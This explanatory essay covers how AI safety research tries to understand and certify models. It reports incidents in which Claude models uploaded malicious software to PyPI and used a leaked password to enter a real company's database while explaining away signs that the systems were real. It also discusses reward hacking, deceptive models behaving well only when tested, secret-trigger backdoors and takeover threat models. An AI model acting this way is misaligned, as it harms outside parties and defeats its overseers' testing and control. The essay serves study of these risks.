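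In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, so that its fictional target would install it. The model had looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number before eventually registering with a disposable email address. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

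Anthropic's first report, in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and called the behaviour misaligned. It found biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

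The researchers reached this conclusion mainly through behavioural experiments. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model settled on its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before.

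Only a flat statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package as planned, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the task worked 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. The researchers suspect that once the model had started a course of action, its own recent steps made it more likely to continue.

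Interpretability played a smaller part. In 44 of the 234 actions in which the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the tool that describes its internal activity in words produced signs of "this is real", which suggests that the written reasoning did not fully match the internal activity. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's descriptions are sometimes made up, and puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions.

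In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but in replays from that point it stopped only 5.5% of the time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried several times to abandon the task but had no way to do so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case that did not involve the configuration mistake, in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions.

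Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Its researchers could build one once they knew what to look for. In 150 simulated runs for each model, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because the software running the test actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, and because a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct.

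Anthropic improved the newer models without a full explanation, much as chemists fixed RG7800 without knowing exactly how it damaged the retina. The company searched its training data for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one, but adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning made such reasoning less common. It also suspects that reward hacking made models more likely to cross boundaries. When its researchers simulated an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, none of the ordinary Claude models carried it out. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

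### How much understanding should researchers aim for?

Some interpretability researchers once hoped to work out everything a network computes. Google DeepMind's team stopped making this its main goal in 2025 and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses a safety problem, tries the simplest methods first, and judges them by results on a measurable task. Neel Nanda opened a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with an example from Sonnet 4.5, where a simple method had salvaged a broken test.

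The team thinks the strongest argument for the change is that the new approach seems useful. It was also disappointed by how little progress the more ambitious work had made. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, extra networks that try to split a model's internal activity into separate, understandable concepts. The researchers measured how accurately these networks could reconstruct the activity, and the scores improved, but they learned little about whether the method was useful. When they tried it on practical tasks, the results were mixed. They had expected detectors built from the separate concepts to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The method was better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. On Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, it did no better than the single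 pair of contrasting prompts.

Two other reasons concern timing. Models now show, on their own, deception and awareness of being tested, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and thinks there is a real chance that AI will match people at most intellectual work in two to five years.

Pragmatic interpretability studies mechanisms, but it shares some of the problems of screening. The DeepMind team warns that a practice task can mislead researchers who focus on it too much. For example, a lie detector could do very well on the task by catching only models that openly write about lying, then miss a model that deceives more carefully. The team recommends regularly checking whether success on the task still predicts success on the real problem.

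Full understanding may be less remote than the team thinks. Many researchers concluded that networks are tangled because single units seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One famous unit in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the apparent tangle came from ordinary flaws in that model's design and in the tools people used to study it. When researchers first examined the model's last layer, they could interpret almost none of its units. Cammarata reports that with later design improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and even if it holds for the largest language models, researchers who knew what each unit responds to would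 still have to work out how billions of them together produce a threat or a refusal.

There is also a case for ambitious research even when it doesn't produce quick results. Nowell and Hungerford could not have planned imatinib when they saw an odd chromosome in 1960, and a rule requiring research to prove useful within ten years might have excluded their work. The DeepMind team accepts that ambitious research should continue as one bet among several. Its reply about timing is still serious, because imatinib didn't reach patients until 41 years after the chromosome was seen.

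Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work and now favours research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor models by reading that reasoning will miss more. Another is that the team needs to investigate incidents such as the break-ins.

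Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, which Kutasov and colleagues found after trying many alternatives. Developers still have to train a model and test it to find out whether the training carries over to very different situations.

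## What could a theory of neural networks show that testing cannot?

A good enough theory could let a developer estimate the probability of a failure too rare to appear in any test. Nobody can yet do this for a trained language model. The most precisely stated attempt comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and so far it works for wide, shallow, untrained networks with random weights. Two other kinds of theory are meant to provide different guarantees. Singular learning theory is about which of several possible solutions training will reach, and the theory of debate is about when a person can trust answers from a system that knows more than they do.

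Rare failures matter because a popular model handles so many requests. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, and at that rate a model would fail 300,000 times in a billion requests. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC, says a very capable system is unlikely to fall for "honey-pots", artificial temptations that testers set up to catch it.

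### Three conditions, each one in a million

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with a simple plan. Developers build a detector that labels each output of a model as catastrophic or not. They search for kinds of input that make catastrophic outputs more likely, and train the model to produce such outputs less often. The plan has two main weaknesses. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, and developers can't measure the rate of catastrophes by running the model if they almost never happen. ARC's recent work is mostly about the second weakness.

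Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Someone who only watches for catastrophes would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one, but if they know about the three conditions, they can estimate the probability of each separately with about a million runs, or three million in total, and multiply the results.

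Three million runs give only a rough answer, because each condition would turn up about once. With 100 million runs for each condition, each would turn up about 100 times, giving a typical error of 10% in each estimated probability and about 17% in their product. The total of 300 million runs is still less than a billionth of 10¹⁸.

The saving depends on the conditions being independent. Suppose instead that the second holds in one of every 100 cases where the first does, and the third in one of every 100 cases where the first two do. Each condition can still hold for one input in a million overall, but a catastrophe would happen once in 10 billion inputs, 100 million times as often as before. Three million separate runs would probably not reveal the difference. The conditions could easily be linked in this way in a model that misbehaves whenever it infers that nobody is watching. The developer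 would have to learn from the model's internal structure whether the conditions are independent, and the example assumes that this hard step is already done.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC has turned the idea into a conjecture about all neural networks, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that an algorithm with a good explanation of a network can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

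| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *M*, *θ* | The design of the network, and its weights |
| *c* | The context, a part of the input that fixes which question someone is asking |
| *x* | The rest of the input, which varies at random |
| *π* | An explanation of the network's structure |
| *G* | The estimator, an algorithm that uses the explanation |
| *ε* | The error that the user will tolerate |

The principle holds that for every design *M* there is an estimator *G*, and for every setting of the weights *θ* there is an explanation *π* at most a constant factor longer than *θ*, such that for every *ε* above zero:

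1. *G* runs in time *O*(time to run *M* once ÷ *ε*²).
2. 𝔼_c[(*G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − 𝔼_x[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ *ε*² × 𝔼_c[Var_x(*M*(*c*, *x*))].
3. *G* is mechanistic.

Here 𝔼 is an average and Var is a variance. The first two conditions describe what sampling already achieves. Averaging *N* random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by *N*. Setting *N* to 1/*ε*² gives the right-hand side of the second condition, so an *ε* of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs.

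ARC's first version of the principle had no context *c*, so an explanation could satisfy it by stating the network's average output. With a random context, the same explanation has to help with so many different questions that it cannot list the answers.

ARC expects the explanation to be a mathematical object that may be as large as the network and just as hard to read. People don't need to understand it, because only the estimator has to use it. Most interpretability researchers, by contrast, want a partial account that a person can follow.

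An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. A second version of the principle is therefore that an algorithm can build the explanation during training, in about the same time as the training takes. If the two take equally long, the cost of making a model doubles, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

Matching sampling would not be enough for safety. An event with probability 10⁻¹⁸ has a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, and so a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁹. With an *ε* of 0.01, the second condition then allows a typical error of 10⁻¹¹, which is ten million times the probability itself. An estimator could satisfy the principle and be no help with the three-condition catastrophe. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network, including the most disorderly ones, will do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have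 a lot of structure to exploit, but the principle doesn't imply this.

### Deducing an answer from the weights

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure, while a sampling estimate is extrapolated from the network's observed behaviour. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

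A mechanistic estimator does not extrapolate from samples, which can look perverse. Suppose a network takes *n* binary digits as input, and a rough first analysis suggests an average output of 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would count only those 100 inputs and estimate 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero when *n* is large. ARC believes that if the network always returns 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can estimate 1. This strictness makes more sense for a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test, since a hundred good answers from such a model are poor evidence about the next one.

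The strict approach can also be more accurate, as ARC shows with an example from number theory. Suppose we score each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and want to estimate the average score. If we check 1,000 numbers at random and find 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, the sampling estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can start by assuming that the scores average zero and that one score reveals nothing about another. The same checks then move its estimate only to 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This second estimate is much better, because the true average up to 2³⁰ is very close to zero, and mathematicians have proved that it tends to zero as the range grows.

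Such an estimate rests on assumptions that the person making it may be unable to prove, and it can be badly wrong if those assumptions are false. ARC responds with what it calls the no-coincidence principle, which says that when a reasonable estimate is wrong by more than chance would allow, there must be a structural reason that someone could add to the explanation. Many mathematicians believe something similar about mathematics, but nobody has shown that the principle holds for the behaviour of trained networks.

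### How cumulant propagation works

ARC's most successful estimator handles multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of neural network. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. This function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network's width is the number of units in each layer.

If the summed input to a ReLU unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we could estimate the unit's average output by trying thousands of values, but calculus gives it directly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Cumulant propagation extends this kind of calculation to a whole network.

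Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which describe how widely each quantity varies and how pairs of them vary together. Third-order and higher cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The algorithm starts with the exact cumulants of the input. At each layer it computes how multiplying by the weights changes them, then approximates the effect of the ReLU and drops all cumulants above a chosen order, *K*. The first-order cumulant at the output is its estimate of the network's average output, calculated without running the network on any inputs.

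ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this as alternating between deduction, which carries out one step exactly, and projection, which simplifies the result. Without projection, the amount of information to track would grow very quickly.

In a wide network with random weights, the covariance between two different units is usually small, so dropping the finer terms causes little error. But a unit's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, and a simple version of the algorithm makes an error in the variance that persists however wide the network gets. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, found this flaw by analysing the errors mathematically, and fixed it. When they removed the fix in an experiment, the error stopped falling with width, as they had predicted.

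### Results for networks with random weights

Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm beats sampling on average when the network is wide enough. For a network of width *n*, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*² to reach a squared error of about *ε*², while their algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*², a factor of *n* less. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, random weights, normally distributed inputs, activation functions simpler than ReLU, and an *ε*² no larger than about 1/*n*².

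The team also tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, and used about 17 billion samples to get the true averages. With two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that in running time the algorithms are often slower than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

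The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. The team changed the network's last step so that it output 1 when a certain sum exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. The average output was then the probability that the sum exceeded 3. Using as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. It outperformed every other method tried until the probability was close to 1 in 57 million. For events this rare, sampling with 5,695 runs is less accurate than guessing zero.

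If estimates like these worked for real models, developers could train against them. Ordinary training can reduce a failure only if it appears in the training examples, while a mechanistic estimate might show how the failure could happen before it does. Wu and colleagues tried this kind of training on a very small scale, teaching a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

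Depth is still a problem for methods that don't rely on sampling. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd held a public contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that in the first phase, where the networks had 32 layers of width 256, the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. For the second phase the organisers quadrupled the width and halved the depth, partly to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. This was reasonable for a research contest, but large language models have many layers, and their developers won't redesign them to make estimation easier.

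### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a mathematical proof by induction, which shows that a statement is true at the start and that each step keeps it true. Every network starts with random weights, so the work on random networks covers the start. The second part would update the explanation after each small change that training makes to the weights. In a trained network, a few particular high-order cumulants can matter a great deal, and cumulant propagation would discard them by default.

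Nobody knows how to find that information in general. According to an ARC researcher's 2026 overview, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. In 2025 it made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the last set of weights was trained.

ARC wants to watch all of training because a finished network may be impossible to understand from its weights alone. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can, in a reasonable time, learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm equally well, nobody could feasibly work out the algorithm by studying the finished weights. Someone who had recorded each piece of structure as it formed might still be able to explain the network.

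Analyzing a network also cannot show what inputs it will receive, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so developers have to collect data on them. ARC is willing to learn about the world from samples, on the grounds that training may have shaped the model, but not the world, to look good to developers. In the simplest case, developers would use samples to estimate the average of a bell curve of inputs, then calculate what the network does across the whole curve. ARC has done little concrete work on harder cases.

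Finally, a developer needs a precise definition of what to estimate. The builders of a catastrophe detector, for example, have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. A goal such as helping users, as the users themselves later judge it, is much harder to define, because a model could also score well by influencing their judgement. According to the overview, this is the most neglected part of the agenda.

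### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left doubting that the full plan could work. His biggest worry was facts that have no explanation inside a network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occur together in its training text, and they occur together because of American history. Anyone explaining the model has to assume such facts. But if they can also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, their explanation covers nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts can be assumed.

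Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to lead it in 2026, replies that the plan has since changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens in the computation and take only facts about the data as given, and it would prefer the simplest facts that are enough. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact about text, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that looks for simple facts should not take it as given. This is a much better answer than drawing a line case by case, but it makes the main task harder. For example, ARC has to explain why a chess program is less likely to win after losing its queen, and the explanation has to be more accurate than playing out games.

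Matolcsi also worried that the search for explanations would waste effort. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, a search for deeper explanations might turn to deriving the law of gravity, which the model may not have learned, and never reach the parts relevant to deception. Christiano answers that there will be one explanation, roughly the size of the model, that records what the model learned in training. The estimator handles unstructured details by using more computation on them. Nobody would then have to decide in advance what is worth explaining, provided that such a compact explanation exists and training can produce it.

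Another objection applies to the example of three independent conditions. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a message is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 messages. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three would be (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But unkind messages may well be untrue more often than others, and that correlation comes from the world rather than the model. ARC accepted that its estimates could not capture such correlations unless the model had learned them, but argued that an estimate only needs to reflect what the model has learned. Matolcsi never found a clear meaning for that standard, and it is too weak for a developer who wants to know the real rate of accidents among users.

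A deceptive model could also behave well until it sees a signal that nobody can yet produce. One example, from Christiano, is the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Any realistic description of the inputs gives those factors almost zero probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to affect training. ARC acknowledged the problem, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

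Matolcsi also pointed to weak early results. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes experiments on small language models with one to four layers. ARC's methods did better than simple sampling but worse than sampling that searches for inputs that make the rare event more likely. The 2026 results on random networks are an improvement because they come with a proof and hold for very small probabilities, but they don't resolve the objections about real data and secret signals.

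If the whole programme succeeded, a developer could certify, for example, that the estimated probability of the model triggering a given detector is below one in a billion for inputs of a given description. This would be far stronger evidence than any feasible number of tests could provide. It would still be a well-founded estimate rather than a proof, and it would depend on the description of the inputs and on the detector.

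The programme could also fail in a fairly clear way. ARC publishes a collection of tiny trained networks, some with only a few hundred weights, and Christiano says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest. If researchers keep finding that no compact explanation predicts how small trained networks behave, or that finding one takes far more compute than training the network, the programme's central assumption is probably wrong. Christiano puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

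### Which solution does training choose?

Many solutions can fit the same training data, and Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory predicts which of them learning will favour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the theory to argue that a developer can describe good behaviour perfectly in the training data and still get a model that does something else.

The theory describes an idealised learner that starts with many possible settings of the weights and updates their probabilities with each example, according to the rules of Bayesian inference. Each candidate solution is a region of similar settings. After *n* examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the learner favours the region with the lowest value of

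*n* × *ℓ* + *λ* × ln(*n*)

Here *ℓ* is the solution's average error on the examples, and *λ*, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. A simple solution has a low *λ* because many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well. The weight given to error grows in proportion to *n*, while the weight given to complexity grows only with the logarithm of *n*. The more accurate solution is therefore always favored once *n* is large enough, but a simpler, less accurate one can be favored before then.

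Suppose the intended solution has an average error 0.001 lower than a shortcut, but its *λ* is higher by 10. The learner selects the shortcut until *n* × 0.001 exceeds 10 × ln(*n*), which takes about 117,000 examples. If the difference in error is only 0.0001, it takes about 1.4 million. The difference is small when the two solutions disagree only in rare situations, which is where some of the most dangerous failures happen.

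Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that alignment may be such a case. Human values include many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a model that has learned them may be more complex than one with a rule of thumb that works on nearly all the training examples. Even long, careful instructions could leave room for such shortcuts. Developers may make this worse when they shrink a model to run on a phone, since that trades accuracy for simplicity.

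Real training differs from the idealised learner because it adjusts one setting of the weights step by step, but there is some evidence that it behaves similarly. In a 2025 experiment by Liam Carroll and others, small networks similar to language models learned to solve simple statistical problems. They first moved towards a general method, which had the lower estimated *λ*, and later settled on memorising the training problems. The simpler solution was the better one in that case, so simplicity is not bad in itself. The experiment supports the theory's account of the order in which solutions appear, but it provides little evidence about whether misaligned solutions tend to be simpler than aligned ones.

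Reinforcement learning complicates this further because the model's actions affect which examples it sees next. The team accepts that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

A mature version of this theory would let a developer certify a training process by showing that, with these data and this much training, it will favour the intended solution over a specified shortcut. The certification would not cover shortcuts nobody had thought of, unless the theory could also list the candidates. The theory would fail if measurements of *λ* could not predict the results of training in cases researchers can check. One such case is training on documents about well-behaved AIs, which changed models' behaviour in some experiments but made little difference in OpenAI's. A useful theory should predict which documents will work.

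### Guarantees through debate

Debate is a way to supervise a system without understanding its internal workings. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training two copies of a model to argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, with a reward for winning. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

The example of a sum explains why the judge can be much weaker than the debaters. Suppose one debater gives a total for a list of about a million numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one of them. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If the overall total is wrong, either the two new totals don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong too. The opponent picks a half with a wrong total and asks for the totals of its two halves. After 20 rounds they reach a single number, which the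 judge checks. More generally, a judge who can check only short calculations could use debate to settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, which probably includes far harder problems than the judge could check from a written argument alone.

That result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge gets the last small step right. It also assumes that the honest debater can find the wrong half, which proved difficult in experiments with people. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many plausible steps. The opponent can be sure there is an error but be unable to find it.

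Theorists have since weakened some of these assumptions. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. In 2025 they proposed a version aimed at obfuscated arguments. One debater breaks the claim into parts, and the other gives a probability for each part instead of identifying the false one. The honest side can then win without much more computation than its opponent if the answer is stable, which roughly means that tiny changes in those probabilities don't reverse it. Nobody knows how many important questions meet that condition.

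A guarantee of this kind applies to the rules of the game, and a developer would need more to certify a model. A 2025 outline by Marie Buhl, Irving and others lists four further conditions: the model must have become good at the game, being good at it must make the model mostly honest, the honesty must last after release, and some mistakes must be acceptable in its work. Because of the last condition, debate could suit a research assistant whose occasional false result someone will catch, but not a system that could do irreversible harm with a single action.

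Developers can test some of this. In experiments where judges answered questions about stories they could not read, they were more accurate after hearing a debate. If that advantage disappeared as debaters became more skilled, or if trained models learned to win with arguments that nobody could untangle, the approach would fail in practice, even though the theorems would still be correct.

### What became of agent foundations

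The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, started earlier and worked on questions further from real systems. From 2014, its researchers asked how an ideal reasoner should behave when it is part of the world it reasons about, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Their best-known result, from 2016, is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them but is far too slow to use.

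If this work had succeeded, it might have let a developer certify a system built to follow an explicit design. Companies instead trained large neural networks whose internal structure nobody had designed, and researchers could not use the theory to show that a trained network resembled the ideal reasoner. In January 2024 MIRI said it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time and would focus on policy and public communication. Its agent foundations team left later that year, and some members have continued the work independently.

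Some of MIRI's questions recur in ARC's newer work. When ARC treats two mathematical facts as uncorrelated, it means a clever gambler with limited computing time would see no connection between them, which is close to the problem that logical inductors address. MIRI's researchers could prove theorems about ideal reasoners, but they had no experiment on a real system that would have shown they were on the wrong track. ARC can check each of its estimates by running the network.

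## Must understanding come before safety for AI?

Developers can test and repair most of today's AI systems without fully explaining them, so understanding does not have to come before safety for those systems. Testing is much less adequate for a superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. If such a system could permanently take control away from people, nobody could safely test whether it would. But nobody could have tried out a theory on such a system either, so understanding might be necessary and still not be enough.

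The argument that understanding must come first goes like this:

1. A very capable AI system could cause a failure that nobody can undo.
2. Tests on weaker systems may not show how a stronger one will behave.
3. A capable system may behave differently when it recognises a test.
4. Developers can therefore be confident in such a system only if they know why it behaves as it does.

### Failures that nobody can undo

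Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that if this also works for very capable AI, people will probably survive it, so researchers who want to reduce the risk of extinction should focus on how the process could fail.

Empirical screening fails if people can't recover from the first serious failure. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023), who leads MIRI, describes a "first critical try", when an AI system can do its own science and is in a position to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He compares it to making a man called Bob dictator of a country. People could first make Bob the pretend dictator of a town and watch how he behaves. But the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he would do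 with an army.

Karnofsky argues in *AI safety seems hard to measure* that an AI system might seize such an opportunity because almost any ambitious aim is easier to achieve if nobody can shut the system down or change it. He also thinks the danger does not require superintelligence, because systems with roughly human abilities could copy themselves until they outnumbered people.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate from 40–50% to 5–8%. Even the lower figure is far above the risk people accept from other technologies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said companies would have to make AI millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

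Small risks also add up when failures are permanent. Suppose each release of a very capable system carries a 1% chance of a failure that nobody can undo. The chance of getting through 100 releases without such a failure is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A drug company can use what it learns from a failed drug on the next one, but after a permanent AI failure there may be nobody able to use the lesson.

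The most common reply is that AI will improve gradually enough for people to learn from smaller failures. In *More Was Possible*, a review of a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Collier argues that continuous progress would give people more than one chance. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, made a similar argument to Transformer. He expects no single new model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models are expensive, they improve fairly slowly during training, and each has so far been only modestly better than the last.

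Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, answers that practice is not the same as a second attempt. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, earlier space missions would provide very useful experience, but there would still be only one chance to deflect it. In a comment on Harms's essay, Collier agreed that the real disagreement is probably about whether gradual progress gives us more than one chance.

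Harms is right about the first system that could take over, since no earlier system offers the same test. But Collier's point matters, because practice on weaker systems can make success with that first one much more likely. How much practice helps depends on how much time people have to learn and whether the lessons apply to the stronger system.

There may be little time to understand AI systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and wants companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes a June report in which Anthropic warned that AI systems could be designing and training their own successors within two years. People could then have only weeks to study each model, even if progress were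 continuous.

### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

In 2022, Karnofsky compared studying the AI of the time to testing drugs only on mice. Models could barely deceive anyone then, so researchers had little to study. They now have more, because models have since blackmailed people in tests and broken into real systems. But Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said in early 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

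A theory can also fail when people apply it outside the conditions in which they checked it. Soares's example is Newton's mechanics, which works extremely well at ordinary speeds. The true momentum of an object is larger than Newton's figure by the factor

1 ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. For a satellite in low orbit the difference is less than one part in a billion. At 90% of the speed of light, the true momentum is about 2.3 times Newton's figure. Engineers could have launched satellites for decades without noticing an error that would ruin a much faster mission. Astronomers did have a few small clues, such as a slight oddity in Mercury's orbit.

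Not every difference between two situations matters, though. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But it is hard to know which differences matter. In the TGN1412 tests, the monkeys had the same target protein as people, but not on all the same cells. Developers who extrapolate from weaker AI models therefore need at least some idea of what produces the behaviour they are testing.

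The AI researcher Beren Millidge agrees that experiments on a superintelligence would be dangerous, but doubts that people can solve the problem by theory alone. Each point in a long argument has many possible next steps, and without experiments nobody notices a wrong one. If each step of a 20-step argument has a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 36% chance.

Millidge also appeals to history. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine in 1712 and James Watt greatly improved the design in the 1760s, but physicists did not begin to work out why such engines have limits until the early 19th century. He considers great advances from reasoning alone very rare, and his main example is Einstein's general relativity. Even the theory of evolution, which follows from facts any farmer could observe, was not worked out until Darwin and Wallace.

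A commenter on Soares's essay adds the example of the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published theory of flight was wrong, collected their own data, and solved steering by improving their gliders. Researchers who insisted on solving steering before anyone improved the gliders might never have solved it.

These examples are good evidence that theory needs experiments, but they don't show that experiments make a superintelligence safe, since even the best available method may not be good enough. Millidge accepts this, and thinks that a 50-year gap between the first superintelligence and a theory of how it works would probably be fatal. He proposes deliberately creating deception and other faults in weak models and using the results to build a theory. Researchers now do this routinely, and call the faulty models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

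Other researchers go further and argue that every alignment plan, whether based on theory or experiment, relies on uncertain extrapolation, because all existing evidence comes from a world without superintelligence. They propose that developers take smaller steps, training each model to be only slightly more capable than the last, and only after showing that the last one was well aligned and explaining why. Developers would also write down what they expect a new ability to change and track how accurate those predictions are.

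Smaller steps in AI capability are not automatically safer, because there are more of them. If one large jump carries a 20% risk of disaster, splitting it into ten steps reduces the total risk only if the risk per step is below about 2.2%, since 0.978¹⁰ is about 0.8. Small steps help most when people can notice and survive a failure at one step, then fix its cause before taking the next. This is a strong reason to slow down, but competing companies and countries would have to slow down together.

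### When a good result hides a problem

Suppose developers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving people less often. Karnofsky points out that the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when someone would catch it. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had used banned drugs throughout his career.

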